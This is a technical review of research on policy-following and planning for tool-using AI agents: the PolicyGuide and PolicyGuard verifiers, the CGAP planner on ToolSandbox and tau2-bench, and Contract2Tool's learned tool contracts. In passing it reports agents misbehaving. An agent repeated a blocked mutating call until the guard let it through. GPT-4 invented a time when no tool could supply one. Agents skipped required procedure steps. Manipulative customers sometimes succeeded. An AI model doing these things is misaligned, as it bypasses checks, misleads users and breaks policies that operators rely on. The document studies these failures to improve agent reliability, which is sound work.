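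*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), an earlier and narrower system from the same team, runs a verifier only when the agent proposes a mutating call, meaning one that changes a record or setting. The verifier reads the whole conversation, checks the call against the policy and a checklist for that tool, and either allows the call or blocks it with a short explanation of what is missing. The team designed PolicyGuide to catch mistakes that happen before any such call.

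### From a policy to a graph

GPT-5.4 writes a workflow graph once for each domain, before any customer arrives. It reads the policy and the tool list, marks the mutating calls and lists the kinds of request a customer might make. It then drafts a procedure for each kind and joins the procedures to a shared opening, in which the agent greets and identifies the customer and classifies the request. Further passes compare the draft with the policy, and a program checks that every tool exists and every node is reachable. The finished graphs have 158 nodes for airline, 104 for retail and 127 for telecom.

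Each node specifies who acts, what they should do and what counts as having done it. An authorization node precedes every mutating call that the policy permits. All the call's prerequisites lie on the path to that node, and a check that the call succeeded comes right after the call. To cancel a retail order, the agent must find the order, check that its status is exactly "pending", get one of the two accepted reasons, summarise the cancellation, get a yes, cancel, and check the result. The instructions for writing the graph treat a longer version of a status as a different value, so "pending (items modified)" shouldn't count as "pending".

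Kang and colleagues checked the graphs against the policies by hand and did not edit the graphs. Translations like this can still contain errors. GPT-5.4 also wrote the airline checklist for PolicyGuard, and Kang and colleagues audited it and found that it covered 34 of 43 policy rules exactly, covered 8 in part and missed one. It also allowed some passengers three free bags where the policy allows four. In both systems the verifier receives the original policy alongside the translation, which should limit the effect of such errors.

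### What the verifier does at each message

The verifier runs whenever the customer sends a message, before the agent answers. A single model call computes

V(π, T, G, H, S) = (d, R)

where π is the policy, T the tools, G the graph, H the conversation so far and S the saved state. The output is an instruction *d* for the agent and an updated record *R* of the customer's requests.

The verifier first sorts the customer's requests. It keeps a continuing request at its saved position in the graph, starts a new one at the entrance, drops abandoned requests and merges duplicates. It then moves each open request forward node by node, judging whether the conversation meets each node's condition. It stops at the first unmet condition, and the missing action becomes the instruction. The verifier accepts facts about an account only when a tool result confirms them, but the customer's own message is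 enough to establish choices and consent. Ordinary code saves the positions and keeps the list of calls that the verifier has authorized.

In an example from Kang and colleagues, a customer asks for flight HAT136 from New York to Los Angeles on 15 November, and the agent goes straight for the booking tool. The verifier leads it back through the procedure:

1. The walk stops at the node for the customer's user ID, so the verifier tells the agent to ask for it.
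2. Once the customer has given her ID, the verifier tells the agent to load her profile.
3. Over the next turns, the agent collects the trip details, searches for flights, checks the booking rules and settles the payment method. It also works out the baggage and asks about insurance.
4. The agent summarises the whole booking and asks for confirmation.
5. The customer says yes. Every earlier node is now satisfied, so the verifier authorizes the booking call and the agent makes it.
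6. At the following turn, the verifier looks for a successful result and closes the request.

If the agent tries an unauthorized mutating call anyway, the program removes the call and runs the verifier again, but only once per customer message. If the agent then repeats the call, it goes through. Kang and colleagues tested this at 13 saved points in conversations by forcing the agent to retry ten times at each. The program stopped every first attempt and let through all 130 retries. Only unauthorized transfers to a human stayed blocked. PolicyGuide therefore depends on the agent being willing to follow its advice.

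For the shirt order, the verifier would have two open requests, one for the colour and one for the address. It follows the workflow for each separately and then merges the two instructions. The published algorithm has no step that checks whether carrying out one request would block the other. The verifier has the policy and both requests, so it may detect the conflict, but the developer can only hope that it does, as with a model that thinks before it acts.

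### Three classes of rule

To see where such guidance should help, Kang and colleagues split the three policies into individual rules and sorted them by what a program or model would need in order to check each one.

| Class | What a check needs | Example | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument-level | Only the call's arguments | At most five passengers per booking | 14 | 0 | 1 |
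| Process-level | Earlier dialogue or lookup results, gathered in any order | The order is pending | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| Workflow-level | Evidence that one required action followed another | After a payment, confirm that the bill is paid | 2 | 1 | 27 |

Workflow-level rules make up just over half of the telecom policy and are rare in the other two policies. Of the 27 telecom rules in this class, 20 come from the technical support manual. Nearly every rule in the manual requires the agent to find a fault, talk the customer through a fix on their phone and test again. An agent can work through the whole manual without making a mutating call.

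Sorting the rules takes judgement. For example, the telecom policy gives numbered steps for changing a customer's plan, but Kang and colleagues class them as process-level because they amount to asking, confirming and then acting. They also class the rule behind the shirt order as process-level, treating it as a duty to remind the customer to list every item first. The only retail rule they class as ordered concerns the handover to a human, so the count misses the shirt order.

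A verifier can't check process-level rules by looking at the call alone. When Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from a version of PolicyGuard that had only the raw policy, the agent completed none of the 104 airline runs that required a change, because the verifier couldn't check whether the customer had agreed to anything. With the dialogue visible, the agent completed 26%.

### Checks that come too late

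A workflow-level rule adds a problem of timing, which Kang and colleagues state as a theorem. Let L(*G*) be the set of complete sequences of events that comply with the workflow *G*. A partial sequence τ is valid if some continuation ρ would complete it properly:

P_G = {τ : τρ ∈ L(G) for some ρ}

A first deviation is a pair (τ, *e*) in which τ is valid but becomes invalid once the agent takes its next action *e*. D_G is the set of all first deviations that can arise. A schedule *S* decides when the verifier runs, and C_S(*G*) is the set of first deviations for which it runs before *e* takes effect. With a verifier that never errs and can always block, every run stays valid if and only if

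C_S(G) = D_G

If the schedule covers every first deviation, the verifier blocks each one and the sequence stays in the valid set. If the schedule misses one, the agent can reach that point and take the wrong action unchecked. No later check can repair the sequence, because if it could still end properly, it would still be valid.

Suppose a telecom agent tells a customer to reset her network settings before asking her to check the SIM card, although the manual puts the SIM check first. The instruction is a message, so a guard on mutating calls doesn't run. The guard may block a later call, but by then the customer has already reset the settings.

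The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions and is mainly useful for showing where a guard is enough. In retail, the agent can usually gather the evidence in any order, so its first deviation is the mutating call, and a guard runs in time. In the shirt order, a guard would also run in time, just before the item change, but the difficulty would be recognising that the customer still needs her address changed. PolicyGuide doesn't meet the theorem's condition either, because its verifier runs only at customer messages, the agent may take several actions between them, and the agent can ignore most of the verifier's advice. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the experiments instead.

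### Results on the three domains

GPT-5.4 served as both agent and verifier, GPT-4.1 played the customer, and each task ran four times. The table gives pass^4.

| Domain | Unguided | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide | PolicyGuide's gain over unguided (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 | 0.160 (0.020 to 0.300) |
| Retail, 114 tasks | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 | 0.018 (−0.070 to 0.105) |
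| Telecom, 114 tasks | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 | 0.421 (0.316 to 0.526) |

The gain is very large in telecom and probably real in airline, but it amounts to two tasks in retail. PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard is clear only in telecom. It is two tasks in airline and one in retail. This is roughly what one would expect from the theorem, since a guard runs too late mainly where the rules require a fixed order.

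The split between kinds of task is less reliable than the totals because the two papers classify the telecom tasks differently. The PolicyGuard paper counts 88 tasks in which the agent must prevent a forbidden change and 26 that require a change, while the PolicyGuide paper counts 43 and 71. In both papers, the unguided agent solved 22 telecom tasks all four times, but these include 14 required changes by PolicyGuard's count and 3 by PolicyGuide's. By PolicyGuide's newer count, PolicyGuide raised the number of required changes completed from 3 to 39 and the number of forbidden changes prevented from 19 to 31.

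Kang and colleagues also compared PolicyGuide with *FlowAgent* (2025), a system that gives the agent a written procedure and adds controllers that guide its next decision or reject an invalid one. They converted the same telecom graph into FlowAgent's format and ran 40 tasks. The unguided agent scored 0.250, PolicyGuard 0.325, FlowAgent 0.350 and PolicyGuide 0.675. FlowAgent and PolicyGuide used the same rules, but FlowAgent leaves the agent to follow the procedure itself, while PolicyGuide uses a second model to follow it at every turn. FlowAgent's developers had found in their own tests that small models could not handle complex workflows, and Yu and colleagues later found much the same with their runtime.

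The airline graph that GPT-5.4 wrote also worked for other agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as agent and verifier, pass^4 rose from 0.480 to 0.680, compared with 0.600 for PolicyGuard. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 0.720 to 0.780, a gain of only three tasks, and PolicyGuard also reached 0.780. The transfer test covers only airline, where order matters little, so it doesn't show that the telecom gain would carry over to other agents.

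### The graph without the verifier

PolicyGuide adds a graph and a second model, and Kang and colleagues removed each in turn. In one version, the agent had the graph in its prompt but no verifier. In another, the verifier ran on the same schedule but had only the raw policy. The table gives pass^4 for GPT-5.4.

| Version | Airline, 50 tasks | Retail, 40 tasks | Telecom, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
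| Unguided | 0.460 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
| Verifier with raw policy | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.350 |
| PolicyGuide | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

The agent given the graph completed no more of the changes that customers were entitled to than the unguided agent did in any domain. In retail, its overall score fell from 23 tasks to 14, a drop of about two standard errors. In *Compile, Then Page*, putting a whole compiled program in the prompt lowered no model's score, but each program covered a single goal. The retail graph covers every kind of request in 104 nodes, and the agent has to find the relevant path itself.

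The version with the raw policy matters most for interpreting PolicyGuide because it separates the effect of the graph from that of the extra reasoning. The full verifier writes more than 2,000 tokens each time it runs, and some of its benefit could come from any second model reasoning at such length. In telecom, though, the agent solved only four more tasks with the raw-policy verifier than without guidance, and the graph added another 13. Saving the verifier's position in a long series of checks apparently helps a good deal when it has to resume them after each message.

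The retail column overstates PolicyGuide's benefit. PolicyGuide solves six more tasks than the unguided agent on these 40, but only two more on the full set of 114. If both results come from the same runs, PolicyGuide solved 41 of the other 74 tasks and the unguided agent solved 45.

PolicyGuard's control experiment also suggests that a separate verifier helps. When Kang and colleagues had the airline agent review its own mutating calls with the same policy and checklist, pass^4 was 0.500, compared with 0.580 for the separate verifier, a difference of four tasks.

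### Successes that skipped steps

An agent can fix the customer's phone without following the manual. To measure this, two of PolicyGuide's developers independently derived lists of required steps from the telecom policy and manual, then reconciled them. The resulting list covers identification, diagnosis before any fix, consent, the order of fixes and a final test. Kang and colleagues then scored 160 runs of each system, four on each of the 40 telecom tasks.

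| Version | Successful | Successful and procedurally valid | Valid share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 79 | 28 | 35.4% |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 | 23.9% |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 78 | 63 | 80.8% |
| Verifier with raw policy | 104 | 68 | 65.4% |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 | 63.4% |

With PolicyGuide, 56.2% of all runs were both successful and valid, compared with 17.5% for the unguided agent. In another 52 successful runs, the agent skipped or misordered at least one step, and Kang and colleagues have not traced the causes. PolicyGuide's successful runs were no more likely to be valid than those of the verifier with the raw policy, so its advantage comes from succeeding more often.

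Putting the graph in the agent's prompt looks much better here than it did in the ablation. It more than doubled the number of valid runs without a second model, and the number of successes stayed the same. A company that cares about procedure as much as outcome might find this useful in telecom, but the retail loss suggests it may not work everywhere.

Kang and colleagues ran a simpler audit for near misses in the other two domains. A near miss is a mutating call that the agent makes in a successful run without first doing a lookup the policy requires, such as cancelling a booking it never opened. The share of such calls in airline was 25.4% for the unguided agent, 32.5% with PolicyGuard and 15.6% with PolicyGuide. In retail the shares were 47.6%, 47.3% and 34.7%. The same audit found no near misses for any system in telecom, because it can't check dialogue or the order of actions on the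 customer's phone.

Small differences in this audit are weak evidence. The PolicyGuard paper reports airline rates of 33.8% for the unguided agent and 29.1% with PolicyGuard, the opposite order from the audit. The audit, which came later, counts only successful runs, and that alone may explain the reversal. PolicyGuide's lower rate in both domains is somewhat better evidence, but a third of its changes to retail orders still lacked a required lookup.

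PolicyGuide failed outright in 18 of the 160 telecom runs. In ten, the verifier sent the customer to a human although the manual offered a fix. In the other eight, the agent announced a transfer but never made the call, and the verifier did not run again in time to correct it.

### Cost and time

The verifier runs 7 to 12 times per task on average. It adds about $0.34 to the agent's own cost for a retail task, $0.40 for an airline task and $0.56 for a telecom task. About two thirds of the added cost is for the text the verifier writes, which comes to about 25,000 tokens per task in telecom. Rereading the policy and graph costs little because the prompts are cached.

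Tasks also take more than five times as long. With a simulated customer who replies immediately, the average telecom conversation went from about 45 seconds to about four minutes. A real customer would notice the wait before each answer.

### An agent that was not reasoning

The unguided agent solved only 38.4% of telecom tasks on a single attempt. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 98.9% for the same model at the highest reasoning effort and 64.3% with reasoning off. Kang and colleagues don't state their reasoning setting, but it was almost certainly off. The unguided pass^4 scores in the two papers are identical, and the PolicyGuard paper specifies a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output less random. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, reasoning is off by default, and a request that sets a temperature with reasoning on returns an error.

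Even so, 26 points separate the unguided agent from OpenAI's score without reasoning. The simulated customer could account for some of this. OpenAI doesn't say which model played the customer in its GPT-5.4 test, and the choice can matter a great deal:

- In *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the model of that name scored 65.1% on telecom with GPT-4.1 as the customer and 92.3% with GPT-5.1. A GPT-5.1 agent hardly moved, from 80.9% to 81.2%.
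- Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, ran a single GPT-5.5 agent with seven different simulated customers. Its telecom score ranged from 83.3% to 96.5%.
- *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports shifts of up to 23.7 points between simulated customers, although its four models kept the same ranking in telecom.

A gap of 26 points is at the upper end of these effects, so the agent's prompt or other parts of the set-up may have contributed too. The comparison within PolicyGuide is still fair, because every version faced the same simulated customer. PolicyGuide shows that a graph and a verifier greatly help a GPT-5.4 agent that doesn't reason.

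The comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, switching reasoning on. OpenAI's 98.9% is an average over single attempts, but it implies a minimum for pass^4. If each attempt fails on 1.1% of tasks, at most 4.4% of tasks can fail at least once in four attempts, so pass^4 would be at least 95.6%, compared with PolicyGuide's 61.4%. The two figures come from different set-ups, and reasoning might help less in Kang and colleagues' version of the test, but it would have to help far less for the second model to be the better option.

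Guidance can also improve newer models less, because they already solve most telecom tasks without it. *XYEval* (2026) lists unguided telecom scores of 87.7% for GPT-5.5, 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 97.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 with PolicyGuide solved 86.6% on a single attempt. But when the customer made misleading suggestions, GPT-5.5's score fell to 76.3% in telecom and from 90.0% to 52.0% in airline. A verifier that accepts only what a tool result confirms might help in such conversations. Kang and colleagues tested agents with manipulative airline customers and found that the attack succeeded in 20.0% of runs against the unguided agent, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. The test had 80 runs per system, too few to tell whether PolicyGuide did better than PolicyGuard.

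Procedure is the other area where a verifier might still help. OpenAI's score depends only on the final state, so it doesn't measure whether a reasoning agent diagnosed the fault before fixing it or asked for consent. Running GPT-5.4 with reasoning and checking it against the same list of required steps would measure this, and would take much less work than building the graph did.

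## Deriving the order of calls from the tool catalogue

PolicyGuide relies on one language model to write the workflow graph and another to follow it. But part of the order is already implicit in the tool catalogue, the list every agent receives of what its tools do and which inputs they require. If a weather tool requires a latitude and a city lookup returns one, the lookup has to come first. A program can work out this order without reading any policy.

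Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) build an agent called CGAP on this idea in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*. Fixed rules compile the catalogue into PDDL, so no language model has to write the formal description. A classical planner then orders the calls.

### Inputs as preconditions, outputs as effects

CGAP calls the name of any input or output, such as "city" or "latitude", a field. The fact Available(*p*) means that the agent has some value for field *p* and can point to its source. Each tool *c* becomes an action:

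pre(c) = {Available(p) : p is a required input of c} ∪ extra preconditions

add(c) = {Available(p) : p is an output of c} ∪ extra add effects

del(c) = extra delete effects

The catalogue supplies the inputs and outputs, and a developer writes the rest by hand. This includes every delete effect, because a list of inputs and outputs never shows that a call makes something false.

For a small weather service, the compiled model looks like this:

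| Action | Preconditions | Add effects |
|---|---|---|
| Look up city | city available | latitude and longitude available |
| Resolve date | day available | date available |
| Get forecast | latitude, longitude and date available | forecast available |

Catalogues always list a tool's inputs but often leave out its outputs. When the outputs are missing, the compiler infers them from documented links between tools, or from the tool's name if the name begins with a verb such as "get" or "lookup". Field names must match exactly after a fixed clean-up, so a tool that returns "lat" does not satisfy one that needs "latitude" unless someone has listed the two as equivalent. The compiler can therefore miss a real connection.

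The extras cover conditions that a tool's inputs don't reveal. Sending a text message, for example, takes a phone number and some text, but it also requires cellular service. Shrestha and colleagues wrote such rules only for the simulated phone in ToolSandbox, where finding the current location likewise requires location services and looking up holidays requires Wi-Fi. The agent can't switch on any of these three while low-battery mode is on. Each setting is represented by two opposite facts, "on" and "off", and changing it adds one and deletes the other. These are the only delete effects in their experiments. *Contract2Tool* (2026), one of several attempts to spare developers from writing such rules, tries to learn preconditions and effects automatically.

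### Five planned actions, seven calls

Suppose a user asks for the "weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday". The planner's state records only that a latitude is available, not its value or the city it belongs to. The planner doesn't have the coordinates of Paris until the lookup returns them, so if it worked with actual values, it would have to predict the lookup's result. Leaving the values out also keeps the planning model the same size however many cities the user names.

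The user wants three forecasts, and each is a separate goal. One city lookup makes coordinates available and one date resolution makes a date available, so the shortest plan has five actions: a lookup, a date resolution and three forecasts. That isn't enough to answer the request, because the agent also needs the coordinates of Nice and the date of Tuesday. It adds the missing calls as it goes:

1. It looks up Paris.
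2. It resolves "next Monday" to a date.
3. It gets the forecast for Paris on Monday.
4. It has no coordinates for Nice, so it inserts a second lookup.
5. It gets the forecast for Nice on Monday.
6. It inserts a second date resolution, for Tuesday.
7. It gets the forecast for Nice on Tuesday.

The program checks each inserted call against the rest of the plan. If the user then says "Use Wednesday instead of Tuesday", the agent needs only two more calls, because it still has the coordinates of Nice.

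### What the model does and what the program does

A language model first lists the results the user wants, quoting the words in the request that support each one. It doesn't list any preparatory steps. The planner then searches for the shortest sequence of actions that produces all the results.

A language model chooses the arguments for each planned call by citing a source for each value instead of writing the value itself. The source is either a passage in the conversation or a field in an earlier tool result, and a program copies or converts the value found there. This prevents the model from inventing values such as a latitude. The model can also insert up to four supporting calls at a time, or stop and ask the user a question, but it can't remove or reorder the calls that deliver the requested results.

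Before each call, the program checks the call's preconditions, sources and argument types, along with any authorization rules. It accepts an inserted call only if the remaining plan would still work. For example, it would reject an inserted call that switches off cellular service if the plan later sends a text message.

After a call meant to deliver a requested result, a verifier compares the outcome with the request. The result counts as delivered only if the verifier finds enough evidence. If the agent used Paris's coordinates for the Nice forecast, the earlier checks would pass because a latitude was available and had a genuine source. But the verifier should catch the error, and the agent can then fetch the right forecast.

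A text message sent to the wrong person or a refund on the wrong order is different, because the verifier checks it only after the call has run. CGAP can check in advance that a call has what it needs, but the model still has to choose the right customer or order. Shrestha and colleagues did not measure how often the model chose wrongly or the verifier approved a wrong result. They recommend that applications ask for confirmation before such calls where appropriate.

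### What "no plan" proves

The planner explores every state it can reach, starting with the nearest. If it runs out of states without reaching the goal, it returns "no plan". This result proves that no sequence of calls that passes the program's checks can complete the request.

To see why, suppose some sequence did complete it. Take the successful calls in order and match each with its action in the model. Let *x* be the facts the program has recorded at some point, and *y* the facts the model predicts at the same point. At the start they are equal. A successful call adds only facts that its action declares and deletes every fact that its action declares deleted, while a failed call adds nothing. Therefore

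x ⊆ y

at every point. The program found each call's preconditions in *x*, so they are also in *y*, and the matched actions form a valid plan. If no valid plan exists, neither does the sequence of calls.

The proof covers only the compiled catalogue. The planner can return "no plan" for a request that the real tools could handle if a tool returns a field that the catalogue doesn't declare, if two tools use different names for the same thing, or if the first model misreads the request. Finding a plan also doesn't prove that the real tools can handle the request. For example, the planner may find a plan for getting the weather in a small village even though the lookup tool has no record of the village.

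The planner also stops after exploring 2,048 states, which doesn't prove that no plan exists. A long request could hit this limit, since twelve independent results have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of finished and unfinished. The search ended in one of these two ways in 11% of turns, but Shrestha and colleagues don't report how many of those were proofs.

### ToolSandbox

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) sets 1,032 scenarios on a simulated phone with 34 tools. In the state-dependency scenarios, a tool works only when the phone's settings allow it. A user might ask to send a text without mentioning that cellular service is off and low-battery mode is on. The message fails until the agent turns on cellular service, which it can't do until it switches off low-battery mode.

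A run's score depends on its milestones, some of which must happen in a fixed order. For the text message, the agent must turn on cellular service and find the contact in either order, and then send the message. Some scenarios also have minefields, which are events that must not happen. If M⁺ is the average match with the milestones and M⁻ the match with the minefields, the score is

score = M⁺ if M⁻ = 0, and 0 otherwise

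Minefields matter most when a necessary tool is missing and the agent should say so. In one scenario, GPT-4 had no way to find the current time, so it made up a time and scored zero.

In 2024, some larger models did worse on state dependency than smaller ones. GPT-4 scored 69.2 and Claude 3 Opus 74.5, compared with 82.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 84.5 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Lu and colleagues found that the larger models tended to make several calls at once, even when one call depended on another.

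### Results with three models

Shrestha and colleagues compared CGAP with a plain agent that calls tools in a loop. They tested both on 120 ToolSandbox scenarios, all 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, 250 travel requests from ComplexFuncBench, and 200 conversations from the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks both the calls and the final state.

Each cell below gives the plain agent's score, then CGAP's, with the 95% interval for the gain in brackets. ToolSandbox scores are averages over three runs. On the other benchmarks, a task counts as solved if at least two of three runs solve it, so the retail scores aren't comparable with pass^k scores elsewhere.

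| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 52.3 → 81.2 (24.5 to 33.4) | 58.6 → 83.1 (20.2 to 28.8) | 72.4 → 86.3 (10.2 to 17.5) |
| ComplexFuncBench | 47.6 → 58.0 (4.8 to 16.0) | 53.2 → 64.0 (5.2 to 16.4) | 60.8 → 66.0 (1.6 to 9.2) |
| BFCL multi-turn | 34.0 → 52.0 (10.0 to 26.0) | 48.0 → 62.0 (7.0 to 21.0) | 56.5 → 62.5 (1.5 to 11.0) |
| τ²-bench retail | 47.4 → 61.4 (5.3 to 22.8) | 33.3 → 44.7 (3.5 to 20.2) | 64.9 → 73.7 (0.9 to 16.7) |

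CGAP scored higher in all twelve comparisons, and none of the intervals includes zero. Its largest gains were on ToolSandbox, the only benchmark with hand-written rules, and the plain agent did not have those rules. With gpt-oss-20b, the score on scenarios with a missing tool rose from 34.2 to 63.6.

With gpt-oss-20b, CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain agent. To test whether the extra computation explained the gains, Shrestha and colleagues had the plain agent check its own work after every failed call and before its final reply. The plain agent then used about as many tokens as CGAP (17% more on retail) but gained only 3.0 to 4.8 points on the four benchmarks.

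### Knowing the rules and planning with them

Having the phone's rules should help an agent with state dependency, whatever planning method it uses. Shrestha and colleagues therefore added each rule, written as a sentence, to the plain agent's prompt. They also tested two replacements for CGAP's planner, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The table gives scores on the state-dependency scenarios with gpt-oss-20b.

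| Agent | Rules | What orders the calls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | None | The model, call by call | 62.8 |
| Plain agent with notes | Sentences in the prompt | The model, call by call | 79.6 |
| CGAP, model as planner | Formal model | The model, in advance | 70.7 |
| CGAP, graph planner | Formal model | A program that ignores delete effects | 89.5 |
| CGAP | Formal model | A search that includes delete effects | 98.4 |

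Giving the plain agent the rules closes just under half of the gap between it and CGAP. The remaining 18.8 points (12.0 to 25.7) reflect everything else in CGAP, including the cited arguments and the verifier. Across all ToolSandbox scenarios, removing the citation requirement lowered performance by 5.4 points, and removing the verifier lowered it by 2.7.

The graph planner gives the cleanest measure of how much delete effects matter. It works backwards from the requested results, collects the calls that supply each missing fact, and puts every supplier before the calls that depend on it. It ignores delete effects, meaning what a call undoes. If a user asks the agent to send a text and turn off cellular service, it may schedule the switch-off first. *The FF Planning System* (2011) uses the same simplification, which it calls a relaxed planning task, to guide its search for a real plan. Using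 the simplified plan as the final plan lowered the state dependency score by 8.9 points (3.6 to 14.5).

On the other three benchmarks, the graph planner scored between 1.8 points lower and 0.5 points higher than the search, differences that could easily be due to chance. The models for these benchmarks contain no delete effects, so the search had no advantage. Most of the benefit of a deterministic planner there comes from matching outputs to inputs, which a simple graph does just as well.

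The missing delete effects matter for the shirt order. Shrestha and colleagues gave the retail tools no extra rules, so CGAP's model doesn't link the item change to the lock. The planner therefore ranks both sequences equally and breaks the tie by the number the first model gave each request. If the first model lists the shirt first, as the customer did, CGAP will change the shirt, which locks the order, and will detect the problem only when the address change fails.

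A developer could add a rule that changing an item deletes the fact "pending". But CGAP's facts aren't tied to a particular order, so a change to one order would appear to lock all of the customer's orders. The phone doesn't have this problem because it has only one cellular setting. In retail, 36 of the 114 tasks involve changes to two or more orders, so the rule would often block valid changes unless the planner could tell orders apart.

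### Letting the model write the plan

The version with a model as planner received the same goals, preconditions and effects as the search, and had one chance to repair an invalid plan. Across the four benchmarks, scores with the model as planner were 4.4 to 16.8 points lower than with the search for gpt-oss-20b, and 5.3 to 11.8 points lower for Qwen3-32B. On state dependency, gpt-oss-20b scored lower as a planner than the plain agent did with a few sentences of notes, though this difference could be due to chance.

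Some of the loss comes from a strict rule that ended the turn if the repaired plan was still invalid, which happened in 23% of turns with gpt-oss-20b and 19% with Qwen3-32B. But on tasks where gpt-oss-20b never wrote an invalid plan, the search still led by 9.8 points. On state dependency in particular, many of the model's plans were valid but changed settings unnecessarily or in a poor order.

Shrestha and colleagues also adapted two older systems in which a model plans before it acts. In *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a model writes all the steps at once, with placeholders such as "#E1" for results it doesn't have yet. A program makes the tool calls and fills in the placeholders, and another model call writes the answer. On six sets of questions, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than a ReAct agent and was 4.4 points more accurate. Xu and colleagues noted that it works poorly when the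 planner has little information about its surroundings. To put a vase in a safe, for example, the planner has to include a search of every cupboard where the vase might be.

*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMCompiler, which has the model write a graph of which calls depend on which. To compare the market values of Microsoft and Apple, LLMCompiler runs both searches at once and does the arithmetic when they finish. The model can also replan after seeing the results. Kim and colleagues reported answers up to 3.7 times faster than ReAct's and accuracy up to about 9% better.

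These gains did not carry over to the four benchmarks. All the scores below are for gpt-oss-20b.

| Agent | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 52.3 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 47.4 |
| ReWOO | 54.1 | 46.4 | 33.5 | 44.7 |
| LLMCompiler | 54.2 | 40.4 | 21.0 | 30.7 |
| CGAP, model as planner | 64.4 | 53.6 | 42.0 | 53.5 |
| CGAP | 81.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 61.4 |

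ReWOO did about as well as the plain agent and used fewer tokens on the three benchmarks with token counts. LLMCompiler did much worse on three of the four benchmarks, often because the small model wrote invalid plans, chose wrong arguments or ended its turn too early. Neither result is strong evidence about the original systems at their best, because Shrestha and colleagues had to adapt both to conversations and ran LLMCompiler's calls one at a time, which removed its main advantage. The comparison still suggests that planning ahead isn't useful in itself when a weak model has to write the plan.

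A dependency graph isn't always useful either. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) tests graphs that record which tool followed which in earlier successful runs and use this to suggest the next one. The better of the two methods gave a reliable improvement in only 4 of 18 comparisons on ToolSandbox and BFCL. For gpt-oss-20b on ToolSandbox, it raised the score from 57.9 to 62.0, less than random suggestions (66.3) or a single instruction to keep trying the tools (64.5).

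CGAP's graph comes from what the tools need and return, so it should be more reliable than a record of past habits. Part of CGAP's gain could come from persistence, because it keeps working until it has delivered every result or has a reason to stop. But the instruction Hwang and colleagues tested raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 6.6 points, while CGAP gained 28.9 points on its own sample of ToolSandbox scenarios, so persistence probably explains only a small part.

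### Stronger models

GPT-5 mini gained much less from the planner. When it wrote the plans itself, its ToolSandbox score fell by 4.8 points (2.1 to 7.4), and its losses on the other benchmarks could be due to chance. It failed to produce a valid plan in only 4% of turns. With GPT-5 mini as the planner, CGAP still scored about 9 points higher than the plain agent on ToolSandbox, so most of the gain there came from the rules and the other checks.

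Shrestha and colleagues did not test any frontier models, and the strongest models may need the planner even less. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks with digital ownership tokens. It gives an agent the same instruction in two situations that differ in one fact, which often determines whether the task is possible. GPT-6.1 Sol handled both situations correctly in 42 of 45 pairs, while gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in CGAP's main tests, did so in two.

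There may be room for improvement on harder tasks. *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses tool-use tasks built from BFCL and ToolSandbox, in which a model picks each action from a menu. GPT-6 Sol scored 99 on the easy tasks, 88 on the medium ones and 66 on the hard ones. These scores can't be compared with CGAP's because of the menus. They also don't show whether the remaining mistakes came from making calls in the wrong sequence, where a planner could help, or from choosing the wrong person, date or order, a choice CGAP also leaves to the model.

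## Predicting what a call will need and change

CGAP's planner could take cellular service into account only because Shrestha and colleagues had written that rule by hand. A company with hundreds of tools that keep changing may have nobody to write such rules. The agent, or a program around it, then has to work out what a call needs and what it changes, using records of earlier calls, the current state of the system or a model's guess about the result.

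### Learning from documentation and past calls

In June 2026, independent researchers Rahul Suresh Babu and Laxmipriya Ganesh Iyer published *Contract2Tool*, which has a language model write a contract for each tool. The contract lists the facts the tool requires and produces, a risk label and sometimes a cost. For example, a tool that updates calendar events might require an event identifier, produce the fact "event updated" and carry a high risk label because it changes an outside record.

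The learning procedure has four steps:

1. A program collects the evidence about one tool. This can include its name, description, input and output format, short documentation and traces of past calls.
2. A language model reads the evidence and writes a contract in a fixed format.
3. The program translates the model's wording into a fixed list of permitted facts, so that "event identifier" becomes `event_id`.
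4. It removes duplicates and rejects any contract that still contains a fact or label outside the list.

A trace records the state before a call, the call itself, its result and the state afterwards. If *s* is the state before and *s*′ the state after, the trace shows directly what the call produced:

produced facts = s′ ∖ s

The reverse difference, *s* ∖ *s*′, would show what the call made false. *Contract2Tool* doesn't use it, because its contracts have no field for such facts. In a real shop, a trace of the shirt change would show "pending" disappearing, but the learned contract would omit this.

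Babu and Iyer tested the method on 100 invented tools, for which they had written the correct contracts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that the model predicted. The first four rows are averages over several models, and the last is for Claude Opus 4.8 alone.

| Evidence | Required facts | Produced facts | Contract entirely correct |
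|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 44% |
| With input and output format | 0.99 | 0.80 | 54% |
| With documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
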